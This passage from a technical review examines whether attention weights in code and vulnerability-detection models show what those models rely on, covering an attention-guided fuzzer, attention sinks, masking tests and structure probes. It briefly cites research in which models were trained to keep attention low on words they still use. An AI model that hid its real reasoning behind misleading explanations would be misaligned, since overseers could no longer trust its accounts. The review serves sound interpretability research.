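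It is less clear which crashes Wang and colleagues counted, because they don't state their rule for deciding whether a crash was the right one. They report that AFLGo took a median of 1,994 seconds to reproduce CVE-2016-6131, and 311 seconds with attention. Kim and colleagues ran AFLGo on the same vulnerability 160 times, for up to 24 hours each, and never reproduced it. The two groups probably used different target lines or different rules. When Kim and colleagues accepted crashes on four consecutive lines instead of only the first, AFLGo's median for CVE-2016-9831 fell from 1,418 seconds to 167. If Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to both versions of AFLGo, the comparison is fair, but some of the speed-ups may be for finding a different bug.

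They also don't report how long the model took to score the code. Kim and colleagues argue that preparation time should count, because each new version of the program needs a new analysis. In their test, AFLGo took 205 seconds to prepare for CVE-2016-4487, longer than the 164 seconds the attention version then needed to find it.

Finally, AFLGo is a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues also ran AFL, which has no target. On the 21 vulnerabilities with a speed-up, AFLGo's mean time was shorter than AFL's on 12 and longer on 9, so the original distances hardly helped. In *LIBAFLGO*, Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the methods of three directed fuzzers, including AFLGo and DAFL, on top of a modern undirected fuzzer. None performed better overall than that fuzzer did without a target. They conclude that many published gains over AFLGo disappear on a modern baseline. It is unknown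 whether the gain from attention would hold up in such a test.

### Do the scores find the defective code?

Wang and colleagues also tested how well attention identifies vulnerable functions, blocks and lines. For functions, they report F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.92 and conclude that attention scores reliably pinpoint vulnerable functions. But these F1 scores measure the classifier's yes-or-no predictions. A detector can classify functions this well while attending to the wrong lines, as LineVul's results on BigVul showed.

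They ranked blocks and lines of code by attention alone. They report an accuracy of over 70% for the top 20% of blocks, almost 80% for the top 40% of blocks, and almost 60% for the top 40% of lines. They don't define accuracy here, and the chance level depends on the definition.

If accuracy is the share of all defective lines that fall in the top 40%, a random ranking would score 40%, and attention does clearly better. If it is the share of functions with at least one defective line in the top 40%, a random ranking would score much higher. For a function with 30 lines, 2 of them defective, the random score would be 1 − (18 × 17) / (30 × 29), or 65%. Attention would then be worse than chance at ranking lines.

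The block results also need a comparison with ranking blocks by size alone, which is missing. A longer block is more likely to contain a defective line because it has more lines, and its summed score also tends to be higher. If the largest 20% of blocks held 60% of the code, choosing those blocks by size alone would find about 60% of the defective lines.

### Spurious attention peaks

Wang and colleagues discuss five vulnerabilities that the attention version failed to reproduce but at least one other fuzzer reproduced. They mainly blame "spurious attention peaks", their term for high scores on lines that look significant but are unrelated to the vulnerability. Their examples are generic error handlers, common parsing routines and distracting keywords. Under their formula, such a peak can halve a block's distance and draw the fuzzer toward the wrong code.

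They attribute other failures to scores that are too flat, especially in programs with large blocks or many functions. The attention is then spread so evenly that the path to the bug doesn't stand out. However, their formula stretches the scores over the whole range from 0 to 1 even if they all lie between 50 and 51, so a trivial difference can triple one block's distance relative to another's. Flat attention could therefore misdirect the fuzzer as much as a false peak.

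Both explanations are plausible, but Wang and colleagues don't show the scores for any of the failed cases. They also don't flatten a suspected peak and rerun the fuzzer, which would test whether the peak caused the failure.

In their discussion, they warn that unusual names and overly long lines can also produce misleading attention scores. For example, a function named `StackOverflow` might get a high score just because of its name. They suggest normalising the token scores or taking more account of context, and elsewhere mention detecting outliers and calibrating attention. They test none of these remedies and don't measure how often names or long lines cause a peak.

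### The missing control

The speed-up shows that changing AFLGo's distances in this way often helped, but not that attention was the reason. The new distances differ from the old ones in at least three respects: they break ties, favour large blocks, and favour code that gets a lot of attention for its size. Wang and colleagues tested neither random weights nor weights based on size, so they can't separate these effects.

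They present the wider spread of the distances as a benefit in itself. In one program, the middle half of the distances lay between 19 and 26 before the change and between 14 and 27 after it. But multiplying the distances by random numbers between 0.5 and 1.5 would also spread them out.

Fuzzers can also weight code without a language model. According to the survey *The Progress, Challenges, and Perspectives of Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2020), the fuzzer AFLChurn weights blocks by how recently or how often programmers have changed them.

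There is some evidence that the size and complexity of code could explain the speed-up. In *SoK*, Weissberg, Imgrund and colleagues (2024) collected 1,621 reproducible crashes from 97 C and C++ projects and compared ways of choosing functions for a fuzzer to target. They checked whether the highest-ranked functions appeared in the stack trace, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. LineVul's predictions did about as well as a random ranking. Simple counts of features such as loops, nested control structures and pointer operations gave the best results, and these counts tend to be higher in larger functions. The comparison used LineVul's predictions for whole functions, so its attention scores might still contain something useful.

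Two controls would help to settle this. The first is to shuffle the attention weights among the blocks of each program and run AFLGo again. This keeps the spread of the weights but removes any connection with the code. If the shuffled weights gave the same speed-up, it would not matter which blocks had the high scores. The shuffled weights might well do worse, because AFLGo averages a seed's distance over many blocks, and random differences largely cancel out.

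The second control replaces each block's attention score with its token count and applies the same cap and rescaling. If this worked equally well, the fuzzer wouldn't need the model. If attention beat both controls, its scores would contain information beyond spread and size that helps a fuzzer, though that information might not be about defects. A fuzzer has to get through a program's input checks before it can trigger a bug, so higher weights on the parsing code that performs those checks could speed it up even if that code is correct.

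## Does a high attention weight mean that the model relied on that token?

A high attention weight does not necessarily mean that the model relied on that token. The weight describes one step inside the network, and later steps also affect the prediction. Language researchers have argued since 2019 about how much the weights reveal. Most of their experiments used models that read English, from small text classifiers to language models with eight billion parameters, so the results may not all hold for code models.

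### From weight to contribution

A weight multiplies a value vector, so a token's effect also depends on that vector's length and direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, define the contribution of token j to the output for token i as

cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ is the value vector after the head's output matrix is applied, oᵢ is the output, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Like the weights, the contributions add up to one, but a single contribution can be negative.

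In the following invented example, all the vectors lie along one line, so a single number can stand for each.

| Token | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.70 | −0.2 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| `free` | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| `buf` | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.86** | **1.00** |

The start marker receives 70% of the attention and slightly reduces the output. Nearly all of the output comes from `free`, which receives 20%.

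Real models show the same gap. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contributions. The first token of each text causes much of the mismatch. For all other tokens, the weights explained 45%, and weight and direction together explained 83%. So for these tokens, the weight gives real but incomplete information about what the token adds to a layer.

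How much a token adds to one layer's output does not show how much it affects the prediction. Each layer adds the output of attention to each token's existing vector (a residual connection), so a token's information reaches the next layer even if no other token attends to it. LineVul's classifier uses only the final vector at the start marker, but a token that the marker does not attend to in the first layer can still influence that vector in a later layer, directly or through another token. Later layers can also cancel out what the first layer passed on.

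Weights from a later layer are closer to the prediction, but they fall on mixtures of tokens.

### The dispute of 2019

The first large tests used non-transformer text classifiers. An encoder turned the words into vectors, an attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier made its prediction from the average. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which estimates how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and leave-one-out, which is the change in the output when the word is removed.

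Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. With a recurrent encoder, which reads the words one after another, the average τ ranged across datasets from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out. With a simple encoder that handled each word separately, agreement with gradients was higher, from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspect that the recurrent encoder mixes information between words, so a heat map may highlight the wrong word.

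They acknowledge that neither measure is a ground truth for importance, and that many irrelevant words could lower τ by adding noise. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Gradients still agreed with leave-one-out more than attention did, by over 0.2 on average.

Next, they changed the attention weights and left the rest of the trained model alone. Shuffling the weights often changed the output very little, even when one word had received much of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. There were exceptions, such as when a model predicted from medical notes that a patient had diabetes. Changing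 the weights then did change the output, perhaps because a few words revealed the diagnosis.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. A trained model computes its weights from the input, and there may be no input that would produce the substitute weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained new models to give similar predictions with different attention weights. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) reports that they could not change the weights much without affecting performance.

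The reply weakens the argument from substitute weights, but it doesn't show that attention is faithful or explain the low correlations. The 2021 paper notes that Wiegreffe and Pinter used their experiment only to criticise the earlier one. It adds that Meister and colleagues later used the same kind of experiment to measure faithfulness, and did find very different weights that left performance intact.

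*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained models to put little attention on a chosen set of words. For most models and tasks, attention to these words fell sharply while accuracy stayed within 2% of the original. This suggests that a model can use a word that receives little attention, though it doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary training.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this more directly. They set chosen weights in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and ran the classifier again. In models that attended to the sentences of a document, zeroing the highest sentence weight changed the decision in 9% to 14% of documents, compared with 2% to 5% for another sentence's weight chosen at random. The top sentence therefore mattered more than a random one but was seldom decisive, partly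 because several sentences may support the same answer.

They then removed items from the top of a ranking until the model's decision changed. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer removals than a random order, but often more than ranking by gradients. In each of their 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that attention becomes misleading when an encoder has already mixed information from different words.

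These experiments used models with far fewer attention operations than a transformer. Serrano and Smith warn that attention with several heads, or in lower layers, might behave differently. LineVul's first-layer attention applies to token representations that don't yet include information from other tokens, but eleven layers separate it from the classifier.

### Removal tests on large language models

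Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran the removal test on four language models of seven or eight billion parameters. They ranked tokens in four ways, set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They also removed the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little harm if the ranking is right. Raw attention was the least faithful of the four rankings in both tests. The other three took account of the value vectors, and including the vectors' direction improved the ranking most.

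*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows that attention can still be useful if some heads are weighted more heavily than others. Averaging the heads is unreliable, so the method learns a weight for each head by removing parts of the input and observing how the output changes. It then performs about as well as methods that need many removals for every new text, with much less computation. LineVul, by contrast, gives its twelve heads equal weight when it adds them up.

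### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their attention on a token that has little to do with the content, such as the first token, a separator or a full stop. Xiao and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), where they tried to get language models to process very long texts while keeping only recent tokens in memory. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that the models' predictions collapsed once the first few tokens dropped out of memory, and that keeping four of them restored the predictions.

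*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) had already described something similar in BERT, the English encoder whose design CodeBERT follows. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the marker that separates sentences. This marker usually occurred twice in 128 tokens, so an even spread would have given it about 1/64 of the attention. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients suggested that changing the amount of attention to the marker would barely affect the output.

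Sinks hardly depend on what the text means. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks persist when the input is random tokens, and that the subject of the text has a negligible effect on its overall measure of sinks. They disappear from Mistral and LLaMA models when the input repeats a single token, because every position, including the first, then has the same internal vector.

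The usual explanation is that each token's weights must add up to one even when no token is useful to the head, and putting the extra weight on a token with a small value vector has little effect on the head's output. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, argue that training reinforces this pattern because tokens with small value vectors receive more attention, which makes those vectors smaller still. When they replaced the softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to add up to one, the sinks disappeared in a small model trained on an artificial task.

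Guo and colleagues also found a head in Llama 2-7B that behaves differently on prose and code. On Wikipedia text, it puts its attention on a sink, and switching it off barely changes the model's predictions. On code from GitHub, it spreads its attention over other tokens, and switching it off makes the predictions much worse. A large weight on a sink can therefore mean that the head is contributing little on the current input.

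Which token becomes an attention sink depends on the type of model. In a decoder, every later token can attend to the first one, while the first never receives information from any other. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that this makes the first token a natural place for surplus attention to go. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that in a translation model with an encoder, the sinks were language tags and punctuation, wherever they appeared.

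Recent work disputes that sinks are idle. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vector points slightly away from those of other tokens, and that shrinking this vector to zero made the model's predictions worse. They propose that it cancels the sum of many small, irrelevant contributions. *BOS Summary* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, cites evidence that the sink stores information about the input as a whole. If either account is right, a model can depend on a sink even though the token means nothing. Deleting the token would then damage the output without revealing anything about the text.

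### Sinks in code models

Code models have sinks too, but not always in the same places. In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, Sharma and Fard (2022) trained a BERT model from scratch on Java. The start and separator markers received average attention between 0 and 0.10, compared with 0 to 0.6 in English. Identifiers and punctuation, such as semicolons and braces, received the most attention. Sharma and Fard point out that these are the most common tokens in code, which may explain part of the result. Punctuation may act as a sink in place of the markers, but Sharma and Fard didn't test whether attention to it affects the output.

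*Anchor Attention, Small Cache* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined four decoders that generate code, using three sets of Python problems. It excluded the attention sinks at the start of the text and counted which remaining tokens received the highest weights.

| Model | Share of top-weighted tokens that were newlines |
|---|---|
| CodeGPT, 0.1 billion parameters | 24.8% |
| PolyCoder, 0.4 billion | 32.4% |
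| CodeGen, 2 billion | 90.8% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 78.2% |

Zhang and colleagues define the last figure as the share of cases in which CodeLlama's highest attention weight fell on a newline, although they also describe it as the share of the model's attention that goes to newlines. In either case, the most heavily weighted token was usually not a keyword or a name.

They suggest that the model stores a summary of each line at its newline. To use this idea, they added special summary tokens to each line and trained the model further. The retrained model kept 97% to 110% of its original performance on the three sets while storing about 30% as much attention data. This shows that a model can learn to compress lines this way, but it doesn't show that ordinary newlines already hold such summaries.

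A tool that scores lines should count attention to a newline if the newline holds a summary of its line, because that attention is indirectly attention to the line's code, but should leave it out if the newline only receives surplus attention. Counting the surplus would change the ranking of lines only if some newlines received more of it than others.

LineVul avoids some of the problem by setting the scores of its start and end markers to zero, but this doesn't restore the attention that went to the markers instead of the code. If the markers received 60% of the attention, the ranking would depend on the remaining 40%. LineVul also uses the first layer, whereas BERT's sinks were strongest in the middle layers. Wang, Yang and colleagues' fuzzer formula adds up all twelve layers, so it is more exposed to sinks if their model's sinks are also strongest in the middle layers.

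### How to test attention on code

For a vulnerability detector, a removal test of attention would work like this:

1. Take functions that the detector correctly labels as vulnerable, and record the predicted probabilities.
2. Mask the tokens with the highest attention scores, for example the top seven in each function.
3. Run the detector again and measure how far each probability falls.
4. Repeat the test with seven random tokens and with the seven tokens that gradients rank highest.

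If high attention weights show which tokens the model relied on, masking those tokens should lower the probability of the model's prediction much more than masking random tokens, and about as much as masking the tokens with the highest gradient scores. Tests that mask whole lines should mask the same number of tokens in each condition, since masking a long line removes more of the input. Attention sinks need a separate test, because masking them may disrupt the model regardless of what the code contains.

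The method of removing a token also affects the result. In an example from *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022), deleting one word of a sentence raised the attention between two others from 0.07 to 0.12. Replacing the word with a marker for unknown words raised it only to 0.08, because the other words kept their positions. But a model may never have seen masked input in training, and *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) warns that this can make an otherwise sound test misleading. A fall in the probability may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the loss of the token. In code, a name often occurs many times, so masking one occurrence leaves the others in place.

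There seems to be no published masking test that isolates attention in a code model. In *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022) call attention a reasonable method for explaining CodeBERT and a related model. They found that the models' attention favoured method names and arguments when writing documentation, and concluded that the models had mostly learned what they should. That conclusion assumes that the models relied on the tokens with high attention weights, and a masking test would check that assumption.

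The closest experiments are the masking tests by Cheng and colleagues, which didn't involve attention. Their results for detectors that read code as a graph show why the comparison with random selection is necessary. In one test, they kept only the parts of each function that an explanation method selected and masked the rest. On BigVul, keeping randomly selected parts also left the prediction almost unchanged, so a good result in this test is weak evidence that an explanation method works. Masking the selected parts and keeping the rest distinguished better between methods.

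Based on the English experiments, attention would probably be better than random selection and worse than gradients at identifying the tokens a code model relied on. Nobody can say by how much until someone runs the test on code.

### Can an unfaithful score find the defect?

Suppose a function's defect is an unsafe `strcpy` on line 6, and a detector gives the function a 90% probability of being vulnerable. Masking that line lowers the probability only to 88%, while masking a harmless call to `parse_legacy_header` on line 12 lowers it to 25%. The detector has learned a shortcut, perhaps because that name was common in the vulnerable functions in its training data.

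A faithful score ranks line 12 first because the detector relied on that line, even though the defect is on line 6. If attention happens to be highest on line 6, it locates the defect but wrongly indicates that the prediction was based on that line. A text search for `strcpy` would also find the defect, without using the model.

Such shortcuts are common enough to matter. Cheng and colleagues found that changes unrelated to the vulnerability could affect the predictions of all seven of their detectors. For one detector, IVDetect, an explanation method scored 74% to 92% on their faithfulness test using the SARD programs, but the code it selected covered 7% to 64% of the lines that trigger the vulnerability.

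LineVul's median of one false alarm is therefore not evidence that the detector based its predictions on the lines it ranked highest. Showing that would require masking those lines and checking whether the predictions change.

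## Does attention follow the structure and meaning of a program?

Several studies have compared attention with the relations that program analysers find between parts of a program. Most date from 2022 to 2024 and cover models with 110 million to 15 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of 2026. The word "semantic" covers several different relations in these studies, and attention matches some much better than others.

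### Syntax, dependence and bugs

This C function contains a bug:

```c
1  void greet(char *name) {
2      char buf[8];
3      int n = strlen(name);
4      if (n > 0) {
5          strcpy(buf, name);
6      }
7      puts("done");
8  }
```

Syntax is how the code is nested. A parser represents this nesting as a syntax tree. In the tree, the parts of the call `strcpy(buf, name)` share a branch, the call belongs to a block, and the block belongs to the `if` statement.

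Control flow is the order in which statements can run. After line 4, the program goes to either line 5 or line 7. Line 5 has a control dependence on line 4 because the condition on line 4 determines whether line 5 runs, while line 7 runs either way and so has no such dependence. Line 4 has a data dependence on line 3 because it uses the value of `n` that line 3 computes.

The semantics of the bug involve several of these relations. The array `buf` holds eight characters, including the one that C adds to mark the end of a string. If `name` has eight characters or more, line 5 writes past the end of the array. The buggy path runs through lines 2 to 5, and a reader has to notice that line 4 compares `n` with the wrong number.

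### Attention and the syntax tree

In *What Do They Capture?*, Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022) studied CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a similar model that also learned from data flow. They calculated what share of the attention weights above a threshold linked two tokens with the same parent in the syntax tree. They concluded that attention aligns strongly with syntax.

This share measures precision, so it doesn't account for relations that attention misses. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, made a similar comparison on 3,000 Python functions and also measured recall, the share of syntactic relations that had a weight above the threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.3, which discards more than 99.5% of all weights, precision was high but recall was very low. Recall is low partly because each token's outgoing weights add up to one, so at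 most three of them can exceed 0.3. If a token is related to nine others, at most a third of those relations can be detected.

Another problem with choosing the head with the best precision is that, as Anand and colleagues found, such heads often do little more than attend to the next token, which nearly always belongs to the same piece of syntax. Suppose a line has ten tokens that all share a parent, and each token attends only to the next one. Nine of the ten links are correct, a precision of 90%, but they cover only nine of the 45 related pairs, a recall of 20%. Wan and colleagues say in a footnote that they excluded neighbouring tokens, so the objection about next tokens may not apply to their figures, but the one about recall does.

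Anand and colleagues then chose heads by F-score and found that a threshold of 0.05 worked best for most heads. With these settings, attention captured 30% to 40% of syntactic relations and about half of data-flow relations. Under the same settings, encoders such as CodeBERT captured fewer relations in their deeper layers, whereas Wan and colleagues had concluded that the last two layers encode syntax better.

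These percentages are for a single head in each layer. Another head may capture some of the relations that the chosen one misses, so the percentages don't show that attention as a whole misses most of a program's structure.

Anand and colleagues also report that attention links keywords and punctuation to each other, and identifiers to each other, but rarely links the two groups. In one function, `if` attended to the keyword `is` but not to the variable `ignore` in the same condition. They argue that this prevents models from understanding which way a program will branch.

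Their own tests of the models' internal vectors weaken this argument. They could use GraphCodeBERT's final vectors for a keyword and an identifier to correctly identify 86% of the pairs that shared a parent and 75% of the pairs that didn't, although they were worse at telling how far apart two tokens were in the tree. Information about `ignore` can also reach `if` indirectly, through other tokens and layers.

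### Control and data dependence

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, looked for attention heads that follow control flow and dependence. For each statement, they divided the other tokens by whether they had a given relation to it. They called a head semantic if the related tokens had significantly more attention in total than the unrelated ones. The table gives the number of semantic heads for Java programs and then for C and C++ programs.

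| Model | Heads | Control flow | Control dependence | Data dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 144 | 129 / 141 | 65 / 93 | 133 / 115 |
| UniXcoder | 144 | 99 / 82 | 50 / 44 | 23 / 58 |
| CodeT5 encoder | 144 | 130 / 128 | 77 / 91 | 111 / 120 |
| CodeT5+ encoder | 384 | 315 / 319 | 199 / 252 | 247 / 208 |
| CodeT5+ decoder | 384 | 371 / 340 | 0 / 0 | 318 / 146 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 960 | 423 / 830 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 977 |
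| StarCoder | 1,920 | 1,372 / 1,844 | 0 / 0 | 1,253 / 1,892 |

One of the CodeLlama figures must be wrong, because the number of semantic heads (977) is larger than the total number of heads (960). The results in the last four rows come from only 100 randomly chosen inputs.

The test compares totals, so its result depends on how many tokens are related. A head that spreads its attention evenly counts as semantic if 60% of the tokens are related to a statement, but if only 10% are, each related token needs more than nine times as much attention as an unrelated one. Small groups of related tokens may help explain the zeros for control dependence, but they can't fully explain them, because the encoder of CodeT5+ has many heads that pass the test for control dependence and its decoder has none. Ma and colleagues suggest that decoders concentrate on the preceding text instead.

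The next statement to run is usually on the next line, so a head that attends more to nearby tokens will often pass the test for control flow. This may explain the high counts. In the BERT model that Sharma and Fard trained on Java, about 30% of attention went to the tokens immediately to the left and right.

The same heads tended to pass in different programming languages, which is better evidence that they have a particular role. For control dependence in CodeBERT, 63 of the 65 heads that passed on Java were among the 93 that passed on C and C++. If the two sets were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 42 heads.

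Ma and colleagues also trained small classifiers to recover the three relations from the models' vectors. Control dependence was the easiest to recover and control flow the hardest, even though in CodeBERT the most heads follow control flow and the fewest follow control dependence. The number of heads that follow a relation is therefore a poor guide to how much the model encodes about it.

Data dependence has a different confounder. Code that uses a value often repeats the variable's name, as lines 3 and 4 of `greet` do with `n`. A head that attends to other occurrences of the same name would therefore seem to follow data flow, even if it ignored the order of assignments.

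### Attention and the cause of a bug

*Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* trained CodeBERT, LineVul, UniXcoder and CodeT5 to detect vulnerabilities on four C and C++ datasets, then compared their attention with the locations of potentially vulnerable statements. This broad category includes calls such as `malloc` and `strcpy`, array indexing, pointer access and most arithmetic. Lines 3, 5 and 7 of `greet` all count as potentially vulnerable, because the category also includes calls to `strlen` and `puts`, but only line 5 overflows the array.

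If B is the set of tokens in these statements, the test selects an equally large set M of tokens with the highest attention scores and calculates

alignment = |M ∩ B| / |M ∪ B|

The median alignment was between 10% and 20% for every model and dataset. An alignment of 20% means that a third of the selected tokens were in potentially vulnerable statements.

The study gives no random baseline, but one is easy to estimate. If a share p of all tokens is in B, a random selection has an expected alignment of about p / (2 − p). This is about 10% when p is 18%, and 20% when p is 33%. Operations on the list are so common in C that shares of this size are plausible, so the medians may be no better than chance.

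Some individual heads did better, with alignment of up to 40% on BigVul and 50% on the D2A dataset. But these are the best of many heads, chosen after seeing the results, and most heads scored between 20% and 30%.

For D2A, the study also compared attention with buggy paths from the program analyser Infer. This is the most direct test of whether attention follows the semantics of a bug, and the median alignment was below 7% for all models. But the test had no baseline, and chance would give 7% if a path contained 13% of the tokens. The functions had 5.3 overlapping paths on average, and the test scored each one separately, so the same attention could hardly match them all. Infer's paths also only approximate the true causes of the bugs.

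The researchers then copied the potentially vulnerable statements to the start of the input. This improved the F1 score in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 9.6 percentage points. Attention alignment with the buggy paths fell, but alignment with the potentially vulnerable statements rose by 51% to 232%, which the researchers consider strong evidence that the models learned to use these statements. However, they counted the copies as part of B, which raises the alignment expected by chance. If 80 of 400 tokens are in B, copying them gives 160 of 480, and the chance level rises from 11% to 20%, an increase of 80% with no change in the model.

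LineVul's F1 score in the study may be better evidence of what the model had learned. It was 0.39 on BigVul, compared with 0.91 in the original paper. Before training, the researchers replaced the whitespace in every function with single spaces, which leaves the meaning of a C program almost unchanged. Other differences in training may have contributed to the drop, but it suggests that LineVul's original score depended heavily on the layout of the code.

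### Which tokens and statements receive most attention?

Studies of token types seem to contradict each other, but they used different models and measures. Sharma and Fard found that identifiers received 30% to 45% of attention in most layers, while keywords and data types received very little. In *Diet Code Is Healthy*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that keywords and data types received the most attention in CodeBERT. They averaged the attention per token, whereas Sharma and Fard's figures appear to be totals for each type. A common type can have a large total even if each of its tokens receives little attention.

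Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues trained CodeBERT to write documentation for Java methods and measured the attention from the generated words to each type of input token. They published the number of tokens of each type and the attention score per token, scaled so that the scores add up to 100. Multiplying each score by the number of tokens gives the total for that type, shown in the last column.

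| Token type | Share of tokens | Score per token | Share of total attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method name | 1.7% | 39.4 | 7% |
| Input variables | 5.6% | 13.9 | 9% |
| Type names | 8.1% | 13.1 | 12% |
| Names of called methods | 5.4% | 10.5 | 6% |
| Local variables | 12.9% | 10.0 | 14% |
| Punctuation, constants and others | 56.9% | 7.5 | 47% |
| Keywords | 9.4% | 5.6 | 6% |

A token in the method's name receives about five times as much attention as a punctuation mark or constant, but punctuation and constants together receive almost half of the total. The distribution also depends on the task. When CodeBERT learned to translate Java into C#, the attention score for the method name fell to 21.4 and the score for called methods rose to 24.3. Attention therefore can't simply reflect a program's meaning, which doesn't change with the task.

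Zhang and colleagues also compared types of statement in Java. Method signatures, which give a method's name and inputs, received the most attention per token, 1.8 times as much as `case` statements, which received the least. `return` statements also scored high, but loops scored low. They conclude that CodeBERT is better at representing plain text than structure. However, signatures always come first, and the analysis didn't separate the effect of content from that of position.

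They used these averages to build DietCode, which shortens a model's input code by keeping only the statements and tokens whose types usually receive the most attention. Zhang and colleagues removed 40% of the tokens in different ways and measured how well CodeBERT matched code to a description. They scored this by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right code always comes first.

| Input | Java | Python |
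|---|---|---|
| Full code | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Shortened by attention | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Shortened at random | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Only the most frequent tokens | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Attention was a slightly better guide than chance. But DietCode uses averages over the whole dataset, and the model was retrained on the shortened code, so this result doesn't test whether the weights explain individual predictions. Part of the advantage may also come from removing whole statements, which did less damage than removing scattered tokens.

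In *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Ni, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined the ten lines with the highest attention in each vulnerable function recognised by LineVul or SVulD, a similar vulnerability detector. They counted 15 kinds of statement and operation in these lines. Function calls and accesses to fields of a data structure made up more than half of the total, while loops and `switch` statements were rare. Ni and colleagues suggest that the models focus on calls and field accesses because these are risky. But C code contains far more calls than loops, and they didn't compare the counts with how often each kind occurs in the functions as a whole.

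### Comparison with where programmers look

Attention can also be compared with eye-tracking data, since programmers presumably look longer at code that helps them understand a program. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, used recordings from three eye-tracking studies to calculate the share of a person's viewing time spent on each word. They then trained the attention of a language model with about 350 million parameters to match these shares. The table gives Pearson correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

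| Task | Between programmers | Between trained model and programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a Java method, with the whole project available | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Describe a single Java method | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Find memory bugs in C | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The model can match people better than they match each other because it learns an average pattern, while each person has individual habits. Its input also included the words that people had looked at. The result shows that a model's attention can be trained to imitate human gaze, but not that ordinary training produces the same pattern. Su and McMillan cite earlier work that found ordinary training doesn't do so for specialised tasks such as reading code.

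When asked to predict the next five words a programmer would look at while reading, two small commercial models, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, got 4% to 5% of the words right, compared with 22% for the specially trained model. This tests the commercial models' ability to predict human reading and doesn't show anything about their attention weights.

Programmers agreed least on where to look when they were searching for memory bugs, the task closest to vulnerability detection. Gaze is therefore a weak standard for judging a detector's attention, since one programmer's gaze also differs from that of most others.

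### Evidence from interventions

More recent studies change what attention heads do and observe the effect, which avoids many of the problems with thresholds and overlaps. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trained a transformer on programs in which variables refer to other variables, so finding the value of `c` after `a = 3`, `b = a` and `c = b` requires following a chain. Replacing the outputs of individual heads showed that one head was mainly responsible for the first step and three others for the second and third. These heads followed data flow between variables with different names, so they weren't just matching names. But the model had learned only this kind of program, and ordinary code is much more varied.

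*Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) switched off attention heads in three code models with up to seven billion parameters. When these models choose between writing a solution and leaving a placeholder comment, they tend to copy what a neighbouring piece of code in the prompt does. Switching off the 16 heads that attended most to the neighbouring code removed 28% to 58% of this effect, while switching off 16 random heads from the same layers removed at most 4%. High attention was therefore a good way to find heads that mattered, although much of the effect remained without them.

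Other recent work is still correlational. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B attended more strongly to the code when it reasoned correctly about programs, especially in a small group of late-layer heads. *CodeTD* (2026) found stronger attention links between the prompt and the generated code when that code was correct than when the model had hallucinated. Neither result shows which relations within the program the attention followed.

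There is good evidence that some heads can follow data flow, which is one meaning of "semantic". The evidence on control dependence is mixed, and no study has shown that attention follows the path on which a bug occurs. Even a head that did so would have little influence on LineVul's line scores, which give all twelve heads equal weight. LineVul's scoring code uses the first layer, where a head can match the name `n` on lines 3 and 4 of `greet` but can't detect that the condition fails to protect the array.

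## How can the names in a program distort attention scores?

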